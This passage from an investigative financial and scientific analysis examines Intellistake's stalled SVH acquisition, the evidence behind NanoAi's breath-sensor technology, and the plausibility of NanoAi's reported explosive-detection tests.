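On January 22, 2026, 30 days after the agreement, Intellistake announced that the CSE had approved the closing. The main condition left was an audit of SVH's accounts, which the company said was in its final stages. It expected to close by the end of March and repeated that forecast on February 11 (Intellistake, 2026). In its March commentary, the company said it planned to include SVH's revenue in its results for the quarter. But on June 11 Intellistake said the purchase still depended on completing the audit requirements.

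The company does not appear to have explained the delay. Digital-asset firms can be hard to audit because the auditor must establish who controls each token and separate clients' holdings from the firm's own. SVH's owners may also have become less eager to complete the deal as Intellistake's shares fell, but there is no direct evidence of this. Relations with the wider SingularityNET group seemed good in the spring. In April, Intellistake (2026) announced a 12-month contract for computing capacity from Singularity Compute, SingularityNET's infrastructure business.

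No closing, amendment or termination appears to have been announced since June. Stockwatch's outdated share count cannot show whether Intellistake issued the SVH shares.

SVH's owners have very likely not received their shares. Intellistake added roughly 17 million shares between March and June 2026, which would be enough to cover the whole SVH payment, but the convertible debenture from 2025 is a closer match. With its warrants, the debenture could turn into 16,879,032 shares, within 1% of the increase. The number of shares reserved for warrants and similar rights also fell, which would happen if investors used those rights, but not if Intellistake issued shares to buy a company. Closing the SVH deal would also have made Casiraghi president, which Intellistake would have had to announce.

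It is less clear whether the agreement is still in force. Canadian rules require listed companies to announce material changes promptly, so Intellistake would probably have announced a formal termination. But at the June 30 share price the payment was worth only about 9% of Intellistake's market value, so the company might have judged a termination too minor to announce. The two sides may also have stopped work without formally ending the contract. Intellistake's annual commentary for the year to June 2026 should give the deal's status.

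### What a fixed number of shares was worth

Intellistake's share price rose and fell sharply while the SVH deal was pending. The company had sold shares privately at C$0.15 in June 2025 and at C$0.87 in September, when each share came with a warrant. On November 3, the stock closed at C$3.18, about 21 times the June sale price. Its high for the year to June 30, 2026 was C$4.10, and it ended that year at its low of C$0.26.

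The table shows what the SVH payment was worth at different share prices. The last column shows how many shares Intellistake would have needed if it had promised C$25 million in value instead of a fixed number of shares.

| Date | Price per share | Value of 14,044,943 shares | Shares needed to pay C$25 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract price | C$1.78 | C$25.0 million | 14.0 million |
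| November 3, 2025 | C$3.18 | C$44.7 million | 7.9 million |
| December 10, 2025 | C$2.00 | C$28.1 million | 12.5 million |
| December 30, 2025 | C$1.74 | C$24.4 million | 14.4 million |
| January 21, 2026 | C$1.10 | C$15.4 million | 22.7 million |
| February 10, 2026 | C$0.69 | C$9.7 million | 36.2 million |
| April 28, 2026 | C$0.52 | C$7.3 million | 48.1 million |
| June 30, 2026 | C$0.26 | C$3.7 million | 96.2 million |
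| August 11, 2026 | C$0.57 | C$8.0 million | 43.9 million |
| Mid-November 2026 | about C$0.31 | C$4.4 million | 80 million |

The June price is from Google Finance, and the November price is converted from Equibles' US-dollar figure. The others are closing prices that Stockwatch printed beside Intellistake's releases, including the December 30 year-end review (Intellistake, 2025).

Because the number of shares was fixed, SVH's owners would have received about 9% of Intellistake at the end of June. That stake was worth C$3.7 million, 85% less than the deal's headline value of C$25 million. If Intellistake had instead promised C$25 million worth of shares, the owners would have received about 39% of the company.

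This may still be fair to the sellers. A fixed number of shares works reasonably well if the values of the buyer and target move together, because the sellers still receive a sensible fraction of the combined company. Both SVH and Intellistake were exposed to the crypto market, so SVH may have lost value too. NanoAi has no such link, so a fall in the price of FET could lower the value of Intellistake's shares without making NanoAi's explosives sensor less valuable.

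Some contracts limit this risk with a collar, which adjusts the number of shares or lets one side withdraw if the share price moves outside a set range. Intellistake does not appear to have announced a collar in either deal.

It is unclear why Intellistake's stock fell. It dropped 45% between November 3 and December 30, even though the company spent heavily on promotion in late 2025. Sales by early investors may have contributed. Buyers in Canadian private share sales usually have to wait four months before reselling, so those who paid C$0.15 on June 30 could probably have sold at a very large profit from about the end of October.

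Intellistake's stock was still volatile after the NanoAi announcement. Its US-traded shares ranged from US$0.18 to US$0.31 on September 3, 2026, according to Google Finance.

### How the two contracts compare

In both contracts, Intellistake pays entirely in shares, which are subject to escrow and trading restrictions, and gives the sellers a place on its board. The main differences are the performance milestones and the loan in the NanoAi contract, whose terms Sterling sets out.

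| Term | SVH | NanoAi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding agreement | December 23, 2025 | August 3, 2026 |
| Payment | 14,044,943 shares at C$1.78 | 34,106,412 shares at C$0.50 |
| Headline price | C$25 million | C$17 million |
| Performance milestones | None announced | Future contracts and revenue |
| Audit of the target | Required | Required |
| Minimum cash at Intellistake | None announced | $2 million |
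| Loan before closing | None announced | Up to US$1.3 million |
| Board seats | One, plus the post of president | Two |
| Closing target | By January 30, 2026 | Within 60 days of meeting the conditions |

The milestones make the NanoAi contract safer for Intellistake's shareholders, because NanoAi's owners must bring in business to earn their shares. SVH's owners would apparently have kept all of theirs even if the firm had lost its clients soon after closing. But NanoAi's owners would receive up to 2.4 times as many shares for a headline price about a third lower, because Intellistake's stock had fallen so far between the two agreements.

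The loan also makes the NanoAi deal riskier. Intellistake's known spending on the SVH purchase was mainly professional fees, including about C$168,000 in legal and accounting costs in the December 2025 quarter. If the NanoAi deal fails after Intellistake has advanced the full loan, the company could lose about C$1.8 million in principal, more than ten times those legal and accounting costs.

If both deals closed on their announced terms and NanoAi met every milestone, then based on Equibles' share count, NanoAi's owners would hold about 17% of Intellistake and SVH's owners about 7%. Casiraghi and the two NanoAi nominees would join the board. Intellistake, which now presents itself as a threat-detection business, would also have a digital-asset specialist as president. It should tell NanoAi's owners and its own shareholders whether it still intends to complete the SVH purchase.

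### What the precedent says about NanoAi

The SVH deal is a good reason to be cautious about Intellistake's timetables. The companies missed their target date for signing the contract, the January closing date, and then the forecast of a closing by March. CSE approval was not enough to finish the deal, so approval of the NanoAi purchase would not mean that closing was near.

Intellistake also publicized SVH's work before owning the firm. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it promoted SVH's dealings with a cloud-computing company, a payments company, a property-token project and a digital wallet. It has promoted NanoAi in much the same way since August, including by launching a website in October. This publicity shows that Intellistake wants to buy NanoAi, but not that the purchase is close to completion.

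One stalled purchase is too little evidence to estimate the chance that the NanoAi purchase will close. Intellistake has completed other transactions quickly. For example, it announced a plan to invest US$150,000 in ST0x on January 27, 2026 and did so by February 3. But that was a small cash investment, much simpler than taking over a company. NanoAi's audit may be easier than SVH's, since NanoAi is a startup with no product in commercial use and probably holds no tokens for clients.

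Delay would probably hurt NanoAi more than SVH. SVH could keep earning fees from its own clients while it waited, whereas NanoAi needs outside money to develop its sensor. SVH's audit was still incomplete 170 days after the binding agreement. A similar delay would leave NanoAi's audit unfinished on January 20, 2027. If NanoAi had received the first loan instalment in August, it would have used nearly all of the six months' funding by then.

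## The Abu Dhabi breath study and the 60,000 tests

Most of the published evidence for NanoAi's technology dates from the pandemic. *E.Co.Tech-electrochemical handheld breathalyzer COVID sensing technology* (Banga, Paul and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, March 2022) describes a prototype of SOTECH Health's breath test, which was tried on hospital patients in Abu Dhabi. Intellistake cites this study and the 60,000 tests in support of NanoAi, but the results of those tests appear to be mostly unpublished.

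### How the sensor measured nitric oxide

The prototype tested for nitric oxide, a gas the airways produce in larger amounts during some kinds of inflammation. Unlike the device in the 2021 press coverage, it did not test for volatile organic compounds.

The researchers expected COVID-19 to raise the level of nitric oxide in breath, but their evidence was indirect. They cited a study that found an enzyme called NOX2 over 40% more active in COVID patients than in other people, and another that linked NOX genes to nitric oxide from the cells lining blood vessels. NOX2 itself makes superoxide, not nitric oxide. Neither finding shows how much nitric oxide an infected person breathes out.

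The sensor was a chip with two gold electrodes shaped like interlocking combs, with teeth 0.2 mm wide and 0.2 mm apart. The researchers covered the electrodes with a tiny drop of an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at room temperature. Ionic liquids conduct electricity and hardly evaporate, so a thin film can be exposed to air without drying out.

When breath passes over the chip, some of its nitric oxide dissolves in the liquid and diffuses toward the gold. The device applies 1 volt across the electrodes. Nitric oxide molecules that reach the metal then exchange electrons with it, producing a very small current. The nearest molecules react first. After that, the current depends on how fast others arrive from farther away, so it fades. The Cottrell equation describes how:

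i = nFAc√D / √(πt)

Here i is the current, n is the number of electrons each molecule exchanges, and F is the Faraday constant (the electric charge of one mole of electrons). A is the area of the electrode, c is the concentration of the gas in the liquid, D measures how quickly the gas diffuses, and t is the time since the voltage came on. The current is proportional to the concentration and inversely proportional to the square root of time. Doubling the concentration of nitric oxide doubles the current, and the current after four seconds is half what it was after one.

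In the laboratory, the researchers read the current five seconds after switching on the voltage. They waited because switching it on also makes ions in the liquid rearrange around the gold, which causes a brief surge of current unrelated to the gas. They tried 0.8, 1 and 1.2 volts, and chose 1 volt and five seconds because repeated runs agreed well at those settings.

To calibrate the chip, the researchers mixed nitric oxide with nitrogen at 50, 100, 150 and 250 parts per billion (ppb). They gave the lowest concentration, 50 ppb, as the limit of detection. The readings fitted a logarithmic curve fairly well, whereas the Cottrell equation predicts a straight line.

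Doctors who use exhaled nitric oxide to assess asthma generally treat less than 25 ppb as low in an adult and more than 50 ppb as high. With a limit of 50 ppb, the chip could not reliably measure the level in most healthy people. It could still flag unusually high levels, but that would help detect COVID-19 only if the disease raises nitric oxide that far.

The researchers also tested the sensor with nitrogen, carbon dioxide, methanol and acetone, which produced an average of about 100 nanoamperes (billionths of an ampere), compared with 700 for nitric oxide at 100 ppb. The difference is good evidence that the chip could tell nitric oxide from those four substances, but breath and room air contain many more.

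### From a breath to a result

The hand-held device took two measurements. It first sampled the surrounding air for a baseline, since room air contains some nitric oxide. It then ran the same sequence while the user blew into the mouthpiece. The user needed to blow for only three seconds. Software compared the electrical currents measured six seconds into each run.

The signal was faint and easy to misread. Temperature, humidity and pressure affected it, so the device measured all three and the software corrected for them. The software then used the slope, curvature and final level of the corrected signal to determine whether nitric oxide was above a threshold.

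Banga and colleagues also found that the chip responded more reliably when air met it at an angle of 30 degrees or less and at a pressure of no more than 1 psi, so they made parts to control the flow. Successive readings drifted downward because one voltage sequence did not fully reset the chip. Running several sequences together reduced the drift. An open-air version would have to overcome these problems without a mouthpiece to deliver a concentrated sample at the right angle and pressure.

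### The trial in Abu Dhabi

The patients came from Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, whose ethics board approved the study in May 2020. The device correctly identified 100% of the infected patients (its sensitivity) and 87.04% of the uninfected patients (its specificity), for an overall accuracy of 91.36%.

The paper gives the number of patients as 81 in the introduction and 84 elsewhere. The percentages show which number the researchers used. In a group of 84 or fewer, a specificity of 87.04% is possible only if the device cleared 47 of 54 uninfected patients and wrongly flagged the other seven. It missed no infections, so those seven were its only errors, and an accuracy of 91.36% then means 74 correct results out of 81. That leaves 27 infected patients:

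| | Device positive | Device negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infected | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Not infected | 7 | 47 | 54 |
| Total | 34 | 47 | 81 |

In its August 11 release, Intellistake gives these percentages for 84 subjects. This must be a mistake, since no whole number of correct results out of 84 comes to 91.36%.

The other three patients may have given unusable samples, or the 84 may be an error. If they were real patients with usable results, including them could have changed the figures noticeably. Sensitivity would have been 90% if all three were infections that the device missed, and specificity would have been 82% if all three were false alarms.

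The trial was also small, so luck could have played a large part in the results. The 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 100% for sensitivity and about 75% to 95% for specificity. A device that misses one infected person in ten would still detect all 27 infected patients about 6% of the time.

Intellistake adds that the results were statistically significant at p < 0.01. That figure refers to the difference between the currents recorded from infected and uninfected patients. A difference that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the two groups were alike. This is evidence that the groups differed, but it doesn't show how well the device sorts individuals, because groups with different averages can still overlap a good deal.

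### What a positive result would mean in a crowd

At an airport or stadium, a much smaller share of people would be infected than in the hospital trial. Suppose 10,000 people arrive at a stadium and 1% have COVID-19. At the trial's rates, the device would flag all 100 infected people and about 1,283 of the 9,900 others. Only about 7% of the people it flagged would be infected, compared with 79% in the trial, where a third of the patients had COVID-19.

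A negative result would be more useful. Even if sensitivity were 87%, the bottom of the interval, only about 13 of the roughly 8,630 people the device cleared would be infected. That is about 0.15%, down from 1% before testing.

This suits the screening role that SOTECH planned for the device. But the stadium would have to arrange almost 1,400 diagnostic tests to find 100 infections, and most of the people it held back would be healthy.

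### The reference test and the threshold

Banga and colleagues describe PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material, as the gold standard for diagnosing COVID-19, but they do not say which test they used to decide who was infected. The hospital probably used PCR. If it used something less accurate, some of the seven false alarms could have been real infections, and some of the patients the device cleared could have been infected.

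Other differences between patients could have affected the results. Asthma often raises exhaled nitric oxide, and smoking tends to lower it. *Potential for Early Noninvasive COVID-19 Detection Using Electronic-Nose Technologies* (Wilson and Forse, 2023) lists diet, drugs, age, other infections and polluted air among the factors that change a person's breath. Researchers often ask people not to eat or smoke for at least three to seven hours before giving a sample, which would be impractical at a stadium gate. The baseline reading in SOTECH's device accounted only for gases already in the room.

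It is also unclear how the researchers set the threshold for a positive result. They trained the algorithm "empirically" and then fine-tuned it with "accumulated experimental and clinical data", but they don't say whether these data included the Abu Dhabi patients' results. If they did, the perfect sensitivity would be much less impressive. Anyone can catch all 27 infected patients by setting the threshold just below their lowest reading and accepting the resulting false alarms, but the same threshold might miss the next infected patient.

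A fairer method is to fix the threshold and then test it on new people. *Overview in Machine-Learning-Assisted Sensing Techniques for Monitoring COVID-19* (Feng and La, 2026) describes a saliva test whose developers trained their software on three-quarters of 172 samples and tested it on the rest. The review also shows that perfect scores are fairly common in small studies. One group reported 100% precision with saliva from 37 donors, and another 100% sensitivity and specificity on 136 clinical samples.

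### A later study of 46 people

Banga later worked on a second study of the hand-held breath test, with 46 participants who had never smoked or had once smoked lightly. Each also took a rapid antigen test. Feng and La report a specificity of 91.11% and a negative predictive value (the share of people cleared by a test who are uninfected) of 97.62%.

Despite these percentages, the device may not have correctly identified a single infected person. If each participant contributed one result, the percentages fit only one breakdown of the 46 participants: 41 people correctly cleared, four false alarms and one missed infection. A device that called everyone negative would have done better on both measures, with a specificity of 100% and a negative predictive value of 97.83%.

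This does not prove that the test failed, because the researchers may have counted repeated readings or analysed only some of the participants. But Feng and La do not give the sensitivity, which would show whether the device can find infections. The antigen test used as the standard could also have missed infections, since Wilson and Forse put the sensitivity of such rapid tests at up to 90%.

Feng and La thought the device could be valuable for quick diagnosis but wanted large clinical trials first. They judged the practical use of electrochemical sensors with machine learning to be "still in its infancy", partly because the sensing materials are hard to keep stable over time. The drift in SOTECH's chip is an example of that problem.

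Wilson and Forse were more optimistic and saw strong potential in breath tests for COVID-19, but their review is mainly about electronic noses. These devices commonly use an array of sensors to recognize a pattern of many compounds, rather than measuring one gas that rises in several conditions. Banga and colleagues themselves expected that detecting several markers together would make diagnosis more accurate.

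### How independent the validation was

In the August 11 release, Dussault described the 2022 paper as "independent evidence" that the technology had undergone serious scrutiny. The headline went further and credited the validation to "one of the world's leading scientific publishers".

The study was not independent of the people developing the device. Four of its seven authors declared a significant interest in SOTECH Health: Craig Micklich, Ben Micklich, Kordel France and Bret Cardwell. The other three, including the sensor's developer, Shalini Prasad, declared no competing interests. According to the paper, the University of Texas at Dallas reviewed and managed the conflict, and the conflict played no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Such interests are common when a company develops a medical device, and they don't make the results wrong. But independent validation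 would require another group to test the device.

The peer review was independent, as Intellistake says, but it is a more limited check. Outside scientists judge whether a manuscript's methods and data support its conclusions, and they do not usually repeat the experiments or handle the device. *Scientific Reports* selects papers for technical soundness rather than importance, so publication there is not a judgement that a technology is ready to use.

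The reviewers seem to have missed several errors. Besides the two patient counts, the paper gives the patients' currents in picoamperes in the text but in nanoamperes, a unit a thousand times larger, in the caption to the same graph. It calls the device "superior to other techniques used for screening purposes" without reporting a trial against any of them. A computer calculation meant to show that nitric oxide readily binds to the ionic liquid compares the energy of the bound pair with that of the liquid alone, when it should also have counted the energy of the unbound nitric oxide.

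The paper is still useful evidence. The team built a chip that responded to nitric oxide at tens of parts per billion, fitted it into a hand-held device and found a difference between infected and uninfected patients. The team offers its data on reasonable request, so Intellistake could ask for the individual readings during due diligence. Those readings would show how much the two groups overlapped, and perhaps what happened to the three missing patients.

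Intellistake argues that the process is "not specific to disease detection" and applies equally to compounds from a security threat. This has some basis, since electrochemical sensors can detect many substances, and Banga, Prasad and two colleagues published work in 2020 on ionic liquids and nitro compounds, a family that includes TNT. But the researchers chose this liquid and voltage for nitric oxide, and Feng and La point out that different targets need different sensing materials. A good result for one gas is weak evidence of the sensitivity or false-alarm rate for another. Intellistake acknowledges in the same release that each new application may need further testing.

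### From 31,000 tests to 60,000

The published studies cover at most 130 people, far below the test counts that the companies have advertised. In January 2022, Phillips-Medisize reported that SOTECH had completed 31,000 breath tests. Molex, the manufacturer's parent company, called them "clinical study tests" in its *Phillips Medisize and SOTECH Health Case Study*. In August 2026, BetaKit reported Intellistake's count for the NanoAi Analyzer, which was about twice the 2022 figure.

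The 60,000 tests probably include SOTECH's 31,000. Both counts refer to a roughly 30-second infection test that Micklich's companies developed, and Intellistake already treats SOTECH's study as evidence for NanoAi. If the counts do overlap, the companies ran about 29,000 more tests after January 2022. Neither Intellistake nor NanoAi appears to have published a breakdown by year, place or device version.

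The total is believable because SOTECH had 175 devices made for clinical trials, and 60,000 tests would be about 340 on each. But the number of tests doesn't show how accurate they were. Validating a result requires comparing it with a reliable answer, such as a PCR test taken at the same time. If NanoAi has PCR results for 60,000 different people, its data set is exceptionally strong. But the same total could come from 200 employees blowing into a device on each of 300 working days, with nobody checking the results.

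Even a fraction of the tests could be very informative if paired with PCR results. Data from 6,000 uninfected people, for example, would narrow the confidence interval for specificity from about 20 percentage points to less than two. A company with data like that would seem to have little reason to rely on a trial of 81 people.

In a statement quoted by Thomas, Micklich said that NanoAi's hardware had been "tested across defense, law enforcement, and healthcare environments", and gave the 60,000 figure in the same sentence. An investor could wrongly conclude from this that many of the tests were for weapons or drugs.

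### The FDA and a rival breath test

SOTECH sought emergency use authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This requires less evidence than ordinary approval, but the FDA still reviews a company's data and weighs the likely benefits against the risks, so its decision would have been a more independent assessment of the device than the journal article.

SOTECH had not received authorization by April 2022. That month another Texas company, InspectIR, won the first US authorization for a COVID-19 breath test, according to Dallas Innovates' *Frisco Startup Lands First U.S. Authorization for COVID-19 Breathalyzer Test*. Intellistake's August 2026 account of the science does not mention an FDA authorization, which would have been a strong selling point, so SOTECH may never have received one. The FDA's public records of emergency authorizations could confirm this. The lack of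 an authorization would not necessarily mean the agency found the test inaccurate, since companies can withdraw requests and demand for COVID-19 screening later fell.

The answer still matters commercially because NanoAi Technologies has promoted the Analyzer to medical professionals. The company would generally need the FDA's permission to sell it for diagnosis in the United States.

InspectIR's results came from a study of about 2,400 people, roughly 30 times as many as the Abu Dhabi study. The table applies both sets of results to the same imaginary crowd of 10,000 people, 1% of whom are infected.

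| | SOTECH prototype | InspectIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the study | 81 | about 2,400 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 91.2% |
| Specificity | 87.04% | 99.3% |
| Infected people missed | 0 | about 9 |
| Healthy people flagged | about 1,283 | about 69 |
| Share of positives truly infected | 7% | 57% |
| Time for a result | under 30 seconds | under 3 minutes |
| Size | hand-held | about a suitcase |

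The comparison is rough because the studies tested different people, possibly at different stages of infection. SOTECH's prototype had the higher measured sensitivity, but it was tested on only 27 infected patients, so its true sensitivity could be lower than InspectIR's. The gap in specificity is much harder to attribute to chance, because even the top of the prototype's interval, about 95%, is well below InspectIR's 99.3%.

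SOTECH's design had advantages in speed and size. InspectIR's machine could process about 20 samples an hour, so screening 10,000 people would take 500 machine-hours. At 30 seconds a test, SOTECH's could in principle handle up to 120 an hour. It would save time at the gate but produce more than 1,200 extra false alarms.

InspectIR also adapted its technology to a new target, in roughly the opposite direction from NanoAi. It started with breath tests for opioids and cannabis, then turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic. The accuracy figures reported with its authorization came from a study of COVID-19, not from its earlier work on drugs.

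## The October 2026 explosive detection tests

NanoAi began testing its standoff sensor against an explosive on October 8, 2026, at its Dallas-Richardson laboratory in Texas. A week later, Intellistake released a video of the first reported detection. According to Sterling, the sensor sampled the surrounding air for 30 seconds to set a baseline, then detected the target 0.80 seconds after it was placed 10 feet (3.05 metres) away.

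Intellistake calls the explosive Targeted Explosive Threat 001 and has not said what it is. On October 22, the company announced "2,000-plus" successful detection tests against it and the start of tests against a second explosive, Threat 002. Micklich said the team had planned to spend longer on the first explosive but that the results showed the sensor was ready. No result for Threat 002 appears to have come out by early December.

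The company has left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the tests. As Sterling noted after the first result, it did not give the amount of explosive, the number of trials or the false-alarm rate, and there was no sign of an independent check. A week later, Intellistake gave the number of successes but not the number of attempts. It did not mention any blank trials, in which the sensor runs with no explosive present, or describe the airflow in the room.

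Some secrecy is reasonable, since the name of an explosive and the smallest amount a sensor can detect might help someone evade detection. But publishing the number of attempts, the number of blank trials and the air speed would reveal very little.

### How explosive vapour reaches a sensor

The sensor appears to detect vapour. Intellistake compares it to a nose, and in August described NanoAi's process as a way to identify "trace airborne signatures". A vapour sensor can detect an explosive only if enough molecules escape from the explosive and reach the sensor.

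Many explosives give off very little vapour. At room temperature, air saturated with TNT vapour contains only 9 parts per billion of it, according to *Qualitative Detection Toward Military and Improvised Explosive Vapors*. For RDX, the explosive in C-4, the concentration is 4.9 parts per trillion, more than 1,800 times lower.

Those are the levels right beside the explosive. If the vapour mixed with enough clean air to dilute it 100 times, the air would contain 0.09 ppb of TNT, or about 49 parts per quadrillion of RDX (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The 2022 breath sensor had a detection limit of 50 ppb for nitric oxide. If the sensor had the same limit for explosives, it could not detect TNT even in saturated air. After the dilution, it would need to be about 550 times more sensitive to detect TNT and about a million times more sensitive to detect RDX.

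NanoAi's new sensor may be far better than the 2022 chip, or Threat 001 may be an explosive that gives off much more vapour. An international treaty also requires manufacturers to add a volatile marker chemical to plastic explosives so that detectors can find them, and a sensor might respond to that marker. The identity of Threat 001 matters because detecting a volatile substance would be little evidence that the sensor could detect RDX.

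A sensor can make up for weak vapour by collecting more air. *Progressive Trends in Hybrid Material-Based Chemiresistive Sensors for Nitroaromatic Compounds*, a review of one family of sensors, notes that vapour detectors must detect extremely low concentrations, sample enormous volumes of air, or do both. A chip small enough for a helmet would probably have to rely mostly on sensitivity.

### Crossing 10 feet in 0.80 seconds

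To cover the distance in the reported time, the vapour would have to travel at:

3.05 m ÷ 0.80 s ≈ 3.8 m/s

A speed of 3.8 metres a second is about 14 kilometres an hour, a gentle breeze outdoors. Air in an ordinary room without a fan usually drifts at 0.1 to 0.2 metres a second, so it would take 15 to 30 seconds to carry the vapour the same distance. That speed of 3.8 metres a second is a minimum, because it leaves no time for the sensor to react or the software to process the reading. If those steps took half the 0.80 seconds, the air would have to move at 7.6 metres a second.

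Molecules also spread through still air by diffusion, their own random motion, but this is extremely slow over several metres. The typical time for a molecule to diffuse a distance L is:

t ≈ L² / (2D)

D is the rate at which the substance spreads, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second for a molecule like TNT in air. Spreading 3.05 metres would take about 775,000 seconds, or nine days. In 0.80 seconds, a typical molecule would diffuse only about 3 millimetres. A more sensitive sensor would not help, because practically no molecules would have reached it.

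Suction makes little difference in so short a time. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, uses a powerful hand-held sampler that draws in about 300 litres of air a minute, according to its *Sniff Test for Explosives Detection Extends Its Reach* (2024). At that rate, it would take in 4 litres in 0.80 seconds. If the air came equally from all directions, all of it would be from within about 10 centimetres of the inlet.

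AskNature describes a mechanical "sniffing" nozzle that extends this reach by blowing jets of air sideways, which helps draw in vapour from farther in front. Such a nozzle could help a vapour sensor, but to explain NanoAi's result it would still have to move air across 10 feet in under a second.

### What could account for the result

A fan or a strong air vent is the simplest explanation. Blowing air from the target towards the sensor is a legitimate way to start testing, since it shows whether the sensor responds to vapour that reaches it. But the 10-foot distance would then mean much less, because a fan could carry vapour farther. Outdoors, the sensor might work well downwind of an explosive but poorly upwind.

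The 0.80 seconds may also not be counted from when the target was put in place. If timing started when the sensor's signal began to rise, the figure would measure how quickly the software recognized the signal. It would leave out the time the vapour took to reach the sensor, which could have been much longer.

Alternatively, the sensor may not rely on vapour crossing the room. Light travels 10 feet in about ten billionths of a second, so for an optical detector nearly all the 0.80 seconds would be processing time. Canada's Department of National Defence's *Detection of concealed explosives* lists funding for an infrared camera with AI and for a sensor that uses photoacoustic spectroscopy, which identifies a substance from the sound it makes when it absorbs light. The Analytical Scientist's *terahertz spectroscopy and deep learning spot hidden explosives* covers a method that uses pulses of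 terahertz radiation, which lies between microwaves and infrared. If NanoAi used a method like these, however, the 2022 breath study would be largely irrelevant to the new sensor, although Intellistake has presented it as the sensor's scientific foundation.

The sensor could also have reacted to something other than the explosive. Temperature, humidity and pressure all affected the 2022 chip, and a pressure change from a moving door would cross 10 feet in less than a hundredth of a second. Anyone who put the target in place would also have stirred the air and breathed out nitric oxide, the gas the 2022 chip was built to detect. There is no direct evidence that any of this happened. NanoAi could rule it out by placing a harmless object of the same size in the same way and checking that the sensor did not respond.

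Intellistake has not explained how the vapour crossed the gap, and Sterling did not mention a fan when describing the test. The video is on YouTube, so viewers can look for a source of airflow, check where the target was during the baseline and see what event starts the timing. But one recording cannot show how often the sensor succeeds or how it responds when no explosive is present.

### What 2,000 successes can show

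Intellistake has published the number of successes, 2,000, but not the number of trials, so readers can't calculate the sensitivity. It would be 100% if NanoAi ran 2,000 trials, but only 20% if it ran 10,000.

If the sensor did succeed in all 2,000 trials, its sensitivity under those conditions would be very high. For a run with no failures, a standard rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials to get the highest plausible failure rate at 95% confidence, which here would be 0.15%. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and the conditions stay the same, so the figure would not apply to a different room, a smaller quantity or a windy street.

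Even a perfect score would leave the false alarm rate unknown, because a broken sensor that always sounded an alarm would also succeed in every trial with an explosive present. To rule this out, NanoAi would need blank trials, with no explosive present, preferably mixed at random with the others and run by staff who did not know which were which. It should also test harmless substances that could confuse the sensor, such as fuel, perfume and cleaning products. By the same rule of thumb, 300 blank trials without a false alarm would show that the false alarm rate was probably below 1%, and 3,000 would show that it was probably below 0.1%.

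There were ten weekdays from October 8 to October 21, so 2,000 tests would mean 200 a day, or one every 2.4 minutes over an eight-hour day. This is feasible, since 2,000 runs of about 31 seconds take about 17 hours, but vapour can linger between runs. Ventilation that replaced a room's air six times an hour would take about 23 minutes to remove 90% of the vapour, assuming the air was well mixed.

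Leftover vapour would raise the baseline for the next test, making the explosive harder to pick out and the trials less independent. NanoAi may have avoided this problem with strong ventilation or several test stations, or it may have counted repeated readings of one target as separate tests.

Testing a second explosive will make the results more informative, but it cannot replace blank trials. Micklich said that if the sensor reads Threat 002 "the same way", NanoAi will have something that reads threats in general. An identical response could mean that the sensor recognizes a feature the two explosives share, or that it responds to many things, including harmless ones. Dussault has spoken of identifying multiple threats with one sensor, which would require it to tell the two explosives apart as well as detect them.

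### Why false alarms matter at a checkpoint

False alarms far outnumbered real infections in the stadium example, and explosives are much rarer at an ordinary checkpoint than COVID-19 was in that crowd. Imagine that a sensor screens a million bags, ten of which contain explosives, and detects all ten:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
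| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 11 |

A false alarm at an airport usually means another scan or a search. With a standoff sensor, someone might close a road or send a robot instead. Operators may also start to ignore alarms after seeing hundreds of false ones.

The problem is worse for a sensor that runs continuously. If a device worn on patrol made one decision a second, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision, it would give about 29 false alarms in eight hours. Software could reduce that number by waiting for several positive readings in a row, but detection would then take longer. The 0.80-second result is hard to assess without the false-alarm rate at that speed.

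### From breath gas to explosives

The closest published link between the breath sensor and explosives is a study from the same university group. In *Characterization of Room-Temperature Ionic Liquids*, Banga, Paul and colleagues (2020) tested sensors on ethylnitrobenzene and 2,6-dinitrotoluene (DNT), a chemical relative of TNT. Both compounds contain a nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms, as do many explosives. Three of the four researchers, including Prasad, later worked on the breath study.

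The researchers coated an electrode with a mixture of an ionic liquid and a polymer, dipped it in a solution of each compound and varied the voltage. When a nitro group gains electrons at the electrode, the current peaks at a characteristic voltage. DNT has two nitro groups and produced peaks at −0.81 and −0.96 volts, while ethylnitrobenzene has one and produced a peak at −0.94 volts. The pattern of peaks could help a sensor distinguish substances, although DNT's second peak is only 0.02 volts from ethylnitrobenzene's.

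Banga and colleagues compared three ionic liquids. One gave no significant response to DNT in this test, while another responded well to both compounds. This difference gives some support to NanoAi's plan to stack several sensors for different threats.

The researchers then put their best liquid on a small chip with comb-shaped electrodes, much like the later breath sensor. They held the voltage steady and read the current after five seconds, more than six times NanoAi's reported detection time. The current rose with the compound's concentration, so the chip worked on a small scale. But a reading at one fixed voltage loses most of the pattern that could identify the compound.

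The main limitation is that all these samples were liquids. The detection limit was 1 part per million in solution, or about 1 milligram per litre. *Qualitative Detection* gives a concentration of 180 ppb for saturated DNT vapour, which is about 1.3 micrograms per litre of air, hundreds of times less. The comparison is rough because an ionic liquid can absorb vapour and concentrate it. The study is evidence that the chemistry can work when plenty of the compound is present, but it did not test detection across a room.

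*Current Trends in Sensors Based on Conducting Polymer Nanomaterials* describes another group's chip, which detected TNT vapour through an ionic-liquid coating that also concentrated the sample. The group heated TNT residue to release more vapour, which NanoAi could not do to a suspect package 10 feet away.

The explosive tests may also have a more direct connection to the breath test. *A Study of a QCM Sensor Based on TiO2 Nanostructures* reports that explosives such as TNT and nitroglycerin slowly break down and release small amounts of nitrogen oxides, including nitric oxide. A nitric oxide sensor could in principle detect this gas instead of the explosive itself. In that study, however, the researchers passed air directly over nitroglycerin for five minutes at a time. Vehicle exhaust and human breath also contain nitric oxide, so a sensor that depended on it could give frequent false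 alarms on a busy street.

### How the result compares with other detectors

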